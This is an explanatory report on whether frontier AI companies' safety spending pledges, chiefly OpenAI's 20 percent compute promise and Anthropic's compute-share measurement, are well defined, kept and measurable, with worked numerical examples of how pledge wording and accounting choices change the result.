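# Measuring whether AI companies' safety spending commitments make their systems safer

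## What does a promise to spend on safety commit a company to?

Frontier AI companies, such as Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety spending pledge is a company's public promise to devote a stated amount or share of its money, computing power or staff to safety. In the best-known pledge, made in July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Such pledges are meant to make systems safer by putting more resources into safety work. Whether they do depends partly on what the company promised, and the wording usually specifies less than it seems to.

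### What the companies spend on

Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips, which companies use to train AI models, run experiments and serve customers. It is Anthropic's largest expense. The company's 2026 prospectus for a public share sale lists $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

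Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides the uses of compute into three. Serving customers means running finished models for people and businesses, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Capability research means building more powerful models and finding better ways to build them. Safety research aims to lower the chance that those models do harm. All three compete for the same chips, so chip time used for safety can't go to customers or capability research. Gan's economic model starts by assuming a company that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research, a split that doesn't describe any particular company.

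Real accounts are harder to interpret. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion of its half-year compute bill on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion, roughly two thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Those two thirds presumably include safety research. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

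"Safety" covers several kinds of work. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models behave as their developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that develops training methods and datasets for this purpose and tests whether models stay honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public account of its safety practices, lists more practical work. Staff and outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). Engineers build classifiers, programs that detect prohibited uses, and the company monitors how people use the models after release. Security staff protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for instance by requiring two people to approve access.

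These activities use very different resources. An alignment experiment on a large model needs a lot of chips, while red-teaming by biologists mostly takes the biologists' time. A classifier that screens live conversations uses compute, but a company could easily count that compute as part of serving customers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation when it measured the safety share of its research compute, and said that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. So a low compute share is weak evidence of neglect, and a company that promises only compute has said little about its red-teamers or security staff.

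### Four ways to word the promise

A company can promise a share of its compute, budget or revenue, a fixed sum of money, or a number of staff. Many promises specify no quantity. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which leading companies accepted in 2023, include promises to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", carry out red-teaming and advance safety research, all without an amount, share or headcount. An outsider could check whether some of these activities took place, but nobody could tell from the text whether a company had spent enough.

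OpenAI promised **a share of its compute** in 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) offered, over four years, 20 percent of the compute the company had "secured to date". The percentage drew the attention, but the total it applies to matters at least as much. The South China Morning Post reported the promise as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips the company had yet to buy.

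An example shows how far apart those two readings are. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips in the year of its pledge and doubles the number every year, so that it runs 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 in the next three years. That totals 1.5 million chip-years over the four years, where a chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading of "20 percent of compute over four years" | Chip-years for safety | Share of all compute over the period | Share in year four |
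| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent of the chips held in year one, kept for four years | 80,000 | 5.3 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 20 percent of all chips in every year | 300,000 | 20 percent | 20 percent |

The company could keep the first promise while safety work fell to a fortieth of its compute. Doubling each year is slow for this industry, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025.

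**A share of budget or revenue** can cover salaries and outside grants as well as chips, so it better fits the range of work described above. The clearest example comes from outside the companies. In 2024, Gan notes, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Here too, the amount promised changes with the base. In the first half of 2025, 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue would have been about $12 million, and 1 percent of its compute bill about $23 million. A year later, revenue had grown fourteenfold and the compute bill not quite fourfold, so the revenue promise would have become the larger of the two, at about $163 million against $90 million.

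**A fixed sum** is the easiest commitment to verify, because it only requires checking whether the money was paid. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research created by the UK AI Security Institute. That is a large sum for academic researchers, but only about 0.015 percent of $50 billion in compute spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because the grant pays for outside research and OpenAI also does its own alignment work. Still, a sum on its own doesn't reveal a company's priorities. Fixed sums also quickly shrink relative to compute spending. An amount equal to 5 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2025 would have equalled 1.3 percent of the bill a year later.

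**A number of staff** seems to be the rarest form of pledge. OpenAI's 2023 announcement promised a new team and named its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, but gave no headcount. A staff pledge would need a rule for counting part-time work, such as an engineer who spends one day a week on red-teaming. It would also need to specify what resources the staff will have, since alignment researchers can do little on large models without chips. About half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute.

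Whatever form the promise takes, the company also has to decide what counts as safety work. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and the announcement described work on misuse, bias and disinformation in current models as a separate, existing effort. A filter against questions about bioweapons would probably not have counted towards the 20 percent, though most people would call it safety work. Work that improves both safety and capability is harder to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in some respects and also easier to sell. Gan says safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can advance capability. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic put safety at about 6 percent of its research compute for one week in July 2026, counting work that served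 both aims equally as capability work. The share would have been higher if Anthropic had counted that work as safety.

Someone then has to report the figure. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would share the results of the research, but it gave no schedule or method for showing how much compute the research had used. In 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish their compute allocation, and said that outside evaluators working inside Anthropic would monitor such figures. That would be clearly better than no reporting. For now, Anthropic mostly assesses itself. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) both defines success against the company's charter and presents the evidence that the company is succeeding.

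How much a company spent on safety before its pledge also matters, but gets less attention. A company that already spends 15 percent of its budget on safety can promise 10 percent and change nothing. None of the four forms of pledge shows additionality, the part of the spending that would not have happened without the pledge.

The effect of a safety commitment also depends on where the resources come from. If a company takes extra safety compute from its customers, Gan argues, stronger models still arrive on the same dates, and customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes the compute from capability research, stronger models arrive later. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but people also live with the risks of each level for longer. Two companies that devote the same share of resources to safety could therefore affect the public's risk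 quite differently.

### From money to harm

Even a perfectly worded pledge covers only the input, which is what the company spends. The activity is the work this spending pays for, and the output is what that work produces, such as a research paper, a test or a safeguard. The outcome is the resulting change in harm or risk.

Suppose a company spends $10 million on a misuse filter (the input). Its engineers collect examples of dangerous requests and train a classifier to recognise them (the activity). They produce a working filter that catches 95 of every 100 dangerous requests in the laboratory (the output). Before the filter, the company's model gave 2,000 dangerous answers a month. If the filter worked as well in everyday use as in the laboratory, that number would fall to 100.

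Now suppose that real users word their requests differently from the test set, and that some of them try to get round the filter, so that it catches only 70 percent in practice. Suppose also that it covers 80 percent of the traffic, because one older product runs without it. The number of dangerous answers it stops each month is then

2,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1,120

and 880 still get through. Fewer dangerous answers are a first outcome, but the aim was less harm in the world. If half of the people whom the filter stops find the same help from another company's model or an ordinary web search, the filter has kept dangerous help from reaching anyone in 560 cases a month. That is 28 percent of the original 2,000, from a filter with a laboratory score of 95. How many of those 560 people would have gone on to hurt someone is a further question, and the company's records could not answer it.

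Earlier steps can also fail. The company might spend the $10 million on general infrastructure that its finance department labels as safety. The engineers might build a good filter that managers never switch on because it blocks too many harmless questions from chemistry students. Growth can also hide a filter's success. If use of the model doubles, dangerous answers rise from 880 to 1,760 a month, close to the number before the filter, even though the filter is just as effective and there would have been 4,000 without it.

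A gap in coverage has already caused trouble at Anthropic, even though the company had paid for its filters and built them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were not running on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also admitted that its February 2026 risk report had not considered those platforms, and it revised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It now thinks it more likely that similar undiscovered problems exist. Neither the amount spent on the filters nor their test scores would have revealed the gap.

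The chain separates three questions that discussions of safety spending tend to treat as one. The first is whether the company spent the money. Ledgers and records of chip use can show this, provided that someone has fixed the base, the period and the definition of safety beforehand. The second is whether the spending produced working safeguards, which engineers would have to test both in the laboratory and under real conditions. The third is whether anyone is safer than they would have been without the extra spending. This is much harder to answer, because nobody can observe the same company in the same years without that spending.

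A model can supply the missing comparison, but only by making assumptions. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan says that such numbers come from a conditional scenario built on judgments about risk. The model assumes that safety compute builds knowledge and that this knowledge lowers later danger, but someone assessing a real pledge would have to establish both.

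## Have AI companies kept the safety spending pledges they made?

The best-documented case is OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge. The team responsible for the work seems to have received a small fraction of the compute it expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written, and its four-year period doesn't end until July 2027. Most later pledges are too new or too loosely worded to judge.

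### OpenAI's 20 percent

In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the purpose of the compute in two different ways. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a new team, Superalignment, and dedicating the compute "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and said the new team was its main research bet but that it expected many other teams to contribute. Most readers would have concluded that the new team would get the bulk of the compute. OpenAI never quite wrote that, and it later relied on the difference between the two descriptions.

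Some of the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged was probably not new spending. Jan Leike, who led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Those researchers must already have been using some chips, and OpenAI didn't say whether their existing allocation counted towards the 20 percent.

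Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, gave the fullest early account, based on about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. These people said that Superalignment only ever got a regular allocation from OpenAI's quarterly compute budget, far below the promised amount. Researchers who needed more compute between quarterly reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

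The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who quickly returned. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never came back to work, which left the team without the one person influential enough to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage began in the team's first days. If that person is right, the firing and its aftermath can't be the main explanation, and OpenAI may never have planned to provide the chips as soon as the team expected.

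Kahn's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check who they were or what they saw. People who wanted more chips are also not neutral judges of whether they got enough. The sources did have a good reason to stay anonymous. They told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Leike went on the record when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement supports the claim of a shortage but not any particular figure.

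OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and describing a safety approach centred on testing the models then in development. This is different work from what OpenAI had promised the compute for, though it may be a sensible approach.

### The promise changes shape

In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and by what steps, and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (US Senate letter, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company continued to uphold the commitment (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always intended it to cover safety work across the company and not only one team. In his answer about the pledge, he gave no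 figure for the compute used so far and no steps for honouring it. The next day Altman restated the promise on social media, in a post that NDTV reproduced.

| Date | Who | Twenty percent of what | Period | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | compute "secured to date" | four years | superintelligence alignment |
| July 2024 | The senators' question | "its computing resources" | none | research on AI safety |
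| July 2024 | Kwon's reply | resources OpenAI "had secured" | "multi-year" | AI safety across the company |
| August 2024 | Altman's post | "the computing resources" | none | safety efforts across the company |

Kwon was right about the team, since the 2023 announcement did mention contributions from others. But he and Altman also broadened the purpose of the commitment. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count work on current models, which it had kept separate in 2023, towards the 20 percent, and so get closer to its target without allocating any more chips. The senators made this easier by leaving "secured to date" and superintelligence out of their question.

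OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute being monitored (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This differs from the pledged 20% because it is measured against the monitored compute, not the total. If monitoring 100 units of compute takes another 20, monitoring accounts for one sixth of the total. There is no sign that OpenAI counts this towards the 2023 pledge, but Altman's wider description of the pledge's purpose would allow it.

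In 2026, The New Yorker published the first estimate of what the team had actually received. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its real resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

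The estimate fits Fortune's account, but the two shouldn't count as fully independent, because Superalignment had about 25 members at the end and some of them may well have spoken to both publications. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the team's chip records, but it seems never to have done so.

### How little the pledge could require

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of the compute in the final year.

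Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and that its total then tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. This growth rate is invented but close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's data centres. The table shows safety compute as a percentage of each year's total.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
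| 20 units in all, 5 a year | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 20 units in all, 2 a year and then 14 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 80 |
| 20 percent of each year's total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 800 |

The last two rows repeat the readings from the earlier example: a fifth of the 2023 chips running for all four years, and a fifth of all compute in every year. Under the two readings that total 20 units, the secured compute is a fixed stock of chip time that researchers use up. That is also a natural way to read "compute we've secured", but it gives safety researchers only a quarter of what they would get from a fifth of the 2023 chips over four years, and a fortieth of what many people took the promise to mean.

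The Superalignment team existed for about ten months, so the New Yorker's estimate of 1 to 2 percent is best compared with Year 1. It is well below both 5 percent and 20 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because its compute was growing during that year. If compute grew steadily from 100 units to 300, it would average about 180, and 1 to 2 percent of that is 1.8 to 3.6 units, which is still less than 5. If the estimate counted chips rather than computing power, and the team's chips were old, the shortfall would be larger.

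OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that other teams could have used the missing compute for the same purpose. The people who spoke to reporters mostly knew about their own team, and might not have known what others were using. The second is that OpenAI could have intended to deliver most of the compute late, in which case 1 or 2 percent in the first year was on schedule. The wording of the pledge didn't rule this out, but the defence is weak because OpenAI had set itself the goal of solving the core technical problems within those same four years. Researchers who get their chips in the last few months can't do much with them by the deadline.

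Murati's reported remark seems odd given these numbers. A fifth of the company's compute may well have been unrealistic in 2023, when every chip had competing uses, but in the example all 20 units come to only 0.7 percent of the fourth year's compute. OpenAI could therefore ignore the pledge for three years and still keep it in full in the fourth.

OpenAI very probably failed to give the Superalignment team what the announcement had led its researchers and the public to expect. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has used, or will use, the promised amount on superintelligence alignment somewhere in the company.

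It is also unclear what the pledge achieved. Leike told the New Yorker that the Superalignment team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", but many of OpenAI's safety researchers later left. About 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI, and only about 16 remained by August 2024, according to one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who spoke to Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI*. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, so closing Superalignment didn't end all of its research. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record. By 2026, the company seemed from the outside to have little interest in this kind of work. Tech Brew recounts that when the New Yorker asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing human extinction or a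 similar disaster, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing".

### Pledges of money since 2023

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has since made a much larger pledge in dollars. In October 2025, it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical solutions for "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the dangers of AI, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. It did not specify how the money would be split between the two. According to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP, it also gave no time frame.

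In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four programmes. He wrote that this includes early investments towards the $25 billion, but two of the programmes, on jobs and on community groups, fall outside the two areas the Foundation had named. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* therefore slightly overstates the contribution by presenting the $1 billion as an early tranche of the $25 billion. Even if all of it counted, the Foundation would need 25 years at that rate to invest the full $25 billion.

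Only part of the money is for safety in the sense of the 2023 pledge. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four fields: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation could keep its promise while spending very different amounts on model safety. If it divided the $25 billion equally between health and resilience, and the resilience half equally among the four fields, model safety would receive about $3.1 billion. If 90 percent went to health and the four fields still shared the rest equally, model safety would receive about $600 million.

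The best reporting covers the spending least related to safety. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, October 2026) names all 163 nonprofits sharing $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. Leodex's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250M to AI economic transition and worker support* describes a further sum for people whose jobs AI affects. For resilience, the Foundation said it would share its strategies and first grants later. Blockchain News, a weak source, gives a figure of $130 million for a resilience programme, about half a percent of the $25 billion. The Foundation's home page in October 2026 doesn't mention the $25 billion, though that may only reflect web design.

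None of this obliges OpenAI to spend more on the safety of its own models. The Foundation pays outsiders, and because its wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, it can give away more when the company does well commercially. Its grants do not replace computing power for safety work inside the company, where the most capable models are.

Smaller grants are easier to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors. The Forum has announced grantees, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes them as universities and independent research organisations working on evaluation, red-teaming and alignment. Outsiders can see that money went to safety researchers, but they can't tell from the joint total how much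 each company gave or whether the research changed how any of them builds its models.

OpenAI's $7.5 million for The Alignment Project is probably the clearest of these commitments. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant (Business Today, 2026), so someone other than OpenAI can say whether the money arrived. The industry's spending on fellowships is harder to total, because it would mean deciding, project by project, what to include. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic offers its fellows funding, mentoring and compute for safety research, while Google's programmes mix safety with many other topics.

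In September 2026 OpenAI made another billion-dollar pledge, this time to provide subsidised access to its own cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical help, rather than cash. The help is for organisations that run essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Water utilities, electricity companies, local governments and community banks in the United States come first. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* reports that many of them defend old systems without the budgets or specialists of large companies, so the help could be valuable to them.

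The billion dollars of subsidised access that OpenAI promised could cost it much less than a billion dollars. Suppose OpenAI gives away a service that it normally sells for $100 and that costs $30 to run. It could report $100 of support after spending $30. At that ratio, the billion would cost OpenAI $300 million, and some of the recipients would later become paying customers. The promise also covers defence against attacks from any source, which is useful to the public but does not make OpenAI's own models behave better.

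Anthropic has made different kinds of commitments. In August 2026 it moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This is closer to a staff pledge than anything OpenAI has offered, but customers also pay for reliability and privacy, so the move should not be counted as adding 150 safety staff. The 6 percent share of AI research compute reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) was a measurement, not a promise to stay at that level.

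In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The plan needs shareholders' approval, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The board may add another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic has not yet disclosed that baseline or explained how it will govern the fund. The money could go to nonprofits, to direct payments to particular groups of people, or to programmes for workers. Some might reach safety researchers, but Anthropic made a charitable pledge, so counting it as safety spending would overstate what the company promised.

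### What was wrong with the wording

It is hard to say when any of the large pledges would count as broken. OpenAI set only an end date for its 20 percent pledge, so it could answer any complaint in 2024 by saying the rest was coming. The Foundation's $25 billion pledge has no end date. A yearly minimum would have helped more at OpenAI than a higher percentage, because researchers could have pointed to a missed target while the team still existed.

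The units used in the pledges are also a problem. Companies can count old and new chips alike as compute and discounts as dollars, and the value of a block of shares depends on the stock market. OpenAI could have avoided the first problem by promising a number of calculations instead of a share of its hardware. A company that gives away its own services could state what they cost to provide.

OpenAI was able to change the scope of its pledge from superintelligence alignment to safety across the company, without announcing any change, because the original text never listed which teams or projects qualified. The pledge also gave no baseline for the old alignment team's compute, so even a complete record of chip use from July 2023 onwards would not show how much of the compute was extra.

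A better version of the 2023 promise might have said that, in each of the next four years, research on aligning future systems would receive at least a twentieth of the computation that OpenAI's July 2023 hardware could perform in a year, on top of what its alignment team used in the year before the promise. It might also have committed OpenAI to publishing the amount every six months. This version takes the least generous reading in the table that still spreads the compute evenly, and adds a baseline. OpenAI would have had to publish a number by January 2024, while the Superalignment team was still at work, and Leike could have said in public whether it was right.

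## How can the safety share of a company's compute or budget be counted?

If OpenAI had promised to report every six months, someone there would have had to calculate its safety share. That share is safety spending divided by a stated total. To calculate it, a company has to decide which total to use, what counts as safety and how to sort thousands of computing jobs, and defensible decisions can change the answer more than fourfold. Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent of its research and development compute, for one week in July 2026, depends heavily on choices like these.

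### One company, four safety shares

Suppose a company uses 140 units of compute in a month, 100 of them for research and development. Within research and development, 6 units go to work that serves only safety, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, and 4 go to dual-purpose work, which serves safety and capability equally. Another 10 go to product safety training, in which engineers prepare a model for sale by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The other 80 go to capability research. Outside research and development, the company uses 35 units to serve customers and 5 to monitor their conversations for misuse.

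| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Calculation | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure safety research | All compute | 6 ÷ 140 | 4 percent |
| Pure safety research | Research compute | 6 ÷ 100 | 6 percent |
| Pure safety research, dual-purpose work and product safety training | Research compute | (6 + 4 + 10) ÷ 100 | 20 percent |
| All of these and monitoring | All compute | (6 + 4 + 10 + 5) ÷ 140 | 18 percent |

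All of these figures are accurate. If the company had promised 20 percent for safety without defining safety, it could say it had kept its promise, and a critic with the same records could say it had delivered a fifth of what it promised.

The choice of total matters because different uses of compute grow at different speeds. If customer demand raised this company's total from 140 to 200 units and research stayed the same, pure safety research would fall from 4.3 to 3 percent of all compute but stay at 6 percent of research compute. Research compute is therefore the better base for measuring how a company balances safety against capability, while all compute is better for measuring how much of its resources it gives up for safety. Whichever total the company uses has to include everything it counts as safety. Monitoring lies outside research, so adding its 5 units to the other 20 and dividing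 by the 100 units of research compute would give 25 percent, which is not a share of research compute or of all compute.

Deciding what qualifies is harder. Product safety training is the largest safety item in the example. A good reason to count it is that it probably does more than most research to stop today's models from giving dangerous answers. But the company would do much of it anyway, since few businesses want a model that insults their customers or helps them break the law. It also does little for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, which are the ones OpenAI's 2023 pledge was meant to address. The company could avoid this argument by publishing the 6, 4, 10 and 5 separately, so that readers could calculate whichever share they wanted.

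### Sorting the jobs

To produce those numbers, a company needs a record of how it used its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a suitable record in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, though they intend it to show whether companies have slowed their capability research. Each company would keep a database of all its workloads. Each entry would give the hours of chip time and could also record the type of chip, the user, the model, and the program or data involved. The company would then weight the hours to account for differences between chips and classify each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities.

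Weighting chip-hours by chip speed matters when some teams get worse hardware, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did. Suppose safety researchers have 10 of a company's 100 chips, and their chips are a third as fast as the other 90. They get 10 percent of the chip-hours but 10 ÷ (10 + 90 × 3), or 3.6 percent, of the computation.

Dean and Larsen's two classes, capabilities and non-capabilities, don't show how much compute goes to safety, because the non-capabilities class includes serving customers. In one of their example disclosures, capability research uses 20 percent of compute and serving customers uses 51 percent. Safety research would be only part of the remaining 29 percent.

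A company could sort its research by team or by computing job. Sorting by team is quick, since everything the alignment team runs counts as safety and everything else counts as capability. But it miscounts work when alignment researchers spend a month helping to finish a product, or when engineers on a product team run a serious safety test. A company could also raise its safety share just by moving a team into its safety department. Sorting by job deals with these cases, but somebody has to judge what each job is for. The researcher who starts a job knows most about it, but may be tempted to choose whichever label gets chips sooner. An independent reviewer wouldn't have that temptation but would know less about the work.

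Dual-purpose work is the hardest to count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that find software vulnerabilities, which can strengthen both defence and attack. A company that trains such a system could accurately describe the work either as cybersecurity research or as making its product more capable.

In its July measurement, Anthropic counted work evenly balanced between safety and capability as capability, and Soni reports that it called its figures conservative for this reason. Counting such work as capability gives the invented company a safety share of 6 percent, compared with 10 percent if it were counted as safety.

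The rule only settles ties, though, and most dual-purpose jobs probably aren't exact ties. The invented company might put each job entirely into whichever class it serves more. If reviewers judge the 4 dual-purpose units to be half safety, the tie rule excludes them and the share is 6 percent. If they judge them to be 60 percent safety, all 4 units count and the share is 10 percent, although a proportional split would give only 8.4. So a company that is strict about ties can still overstate its safety work if many of its jobs lean slightly towards safety, or understate it if most lean towards capability. Whether Anthropic's 6 percent is conservative overall depends on how it treated the jobs that were nearly evenly split.

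Splitting every job in proportion would avoid the jump, but reviewers can't estimate the proportions precisely enough. It seems better to report dual-purpose work as its own category. The invented company could then say that its safety research took between 6 and 10 percent of research compute, and nobody would need to trust its judgment about the 4 dual-purpose units.

### Which week, and how large an error

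The period measured can matter as much as the definition, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a safety team uses 5 units of compute every week. Research as a whole uses 50 units in each of the year's 22 ordinary weeks and 100 in each of the 30 weeks with a large training run. The safety share is 10 percent in an ordinary week and 5 percent in a training week, though the safety team does the same work in both. Over the whole year, the share is 6.3 percent (260 units out of 4,100).

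A company that picks a week after seeing its records could report a safety share of 10 percent. It could also reach 7.1 percent by averaging the 52 weekly percentages, which gives a quiet week as much weight as a busy one. A sounder method is to divide the year's safety compute by the year's total compute. A company that can only sample some weeks should choose them at random or name them in advance.

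Labelling errors also distort a small share more than a large one. Suppose safety really takes 6 units of every 100. An automatic classifier correctly labels 90 percent of the safety work, and wrongly labels 5 percent of the capability work as safety. The company would measure

6 × 0.90 + 94 × 0.05 = 5.4 + 4.7 = 10.1 percent

and nearly half of its apparent safety work would be capability research. A classifier that is right about 95 percent of the time has exaggerated the safety share by two thirds, because there is so much more capability work for it to get wrong.

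The company can correct for this if it knows the two error rates, which it could estimate by having people check a random sample of jobs. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured share, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that is (10.1 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), which brings the share back to 6 percent. The correction depends on how accurately people label the sample, and they will disagree about dual-purpose jobs too. A company should therefore publish the error rates as well as the corrected share.

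Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error in their method to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. If they mean 6 percentage points, the error would matter little for their example of a company that hasn't slowed down, which uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research. But for a company that uses 6 percent of its compute for safety, the error could be as large as the safety share itself. The method may therefore be accurate enough to show that a company has slowed its capability research but too rough to show whether it has met a small safety pledge. If they instead mean 6 percent of the measured share, the estimate for that company would fall between about 5.6 and 6.4 percent, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

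### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic published its measurement on 17 September 2026, as one of three it proposed for tracking AI development inside frontier companies. The other two cover how much of the research is done by AI and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. The 6 percent comes from a single sample week, 13–20 July according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic also published a figure of 12 percent, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni reports for Reuters that safety's share of the compute for research carried out by AI itself rose to 12 percent, and the Indian Express describes the figure the same way. EconoTimes instead reports that AI-driven research made up about 12 percent of all research and development compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety's share.

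The Reuters reading is probably right. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research, which makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. Reuters and Bloomberg reported on the announcement within a day, while EconoTimes, a much smaller outlet, published its version more than five weeks later. The Indian Express article adds less weight because it relies on Reuters for much else. Ghaffary describes the compute as going to "safety monitoring", which would be a different activity, like the 5 units outside research in the invented company, but this looks like loose wording, since the other three accounts all describe a share of research compute.

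If 12 percent is the safety share of AI-driven research, that research leaned more towards safety than the rest of Anthropic's research did. It also can't have used more than half of the research compute, because 12 percent of half is the full 6 percent. If it used a quarter, it would have contributed 3 of the 6 points, and safety would have taken only 4 percent of the remaining research. On the EconoTimes reading, 12 percent is the share of research compute that AI-driven work used, and the safety share of that work is unknown. On either reading, it would be wrong to add the 6 and the 12 together or to quote 12 percent as Anthropic's overall safety share.

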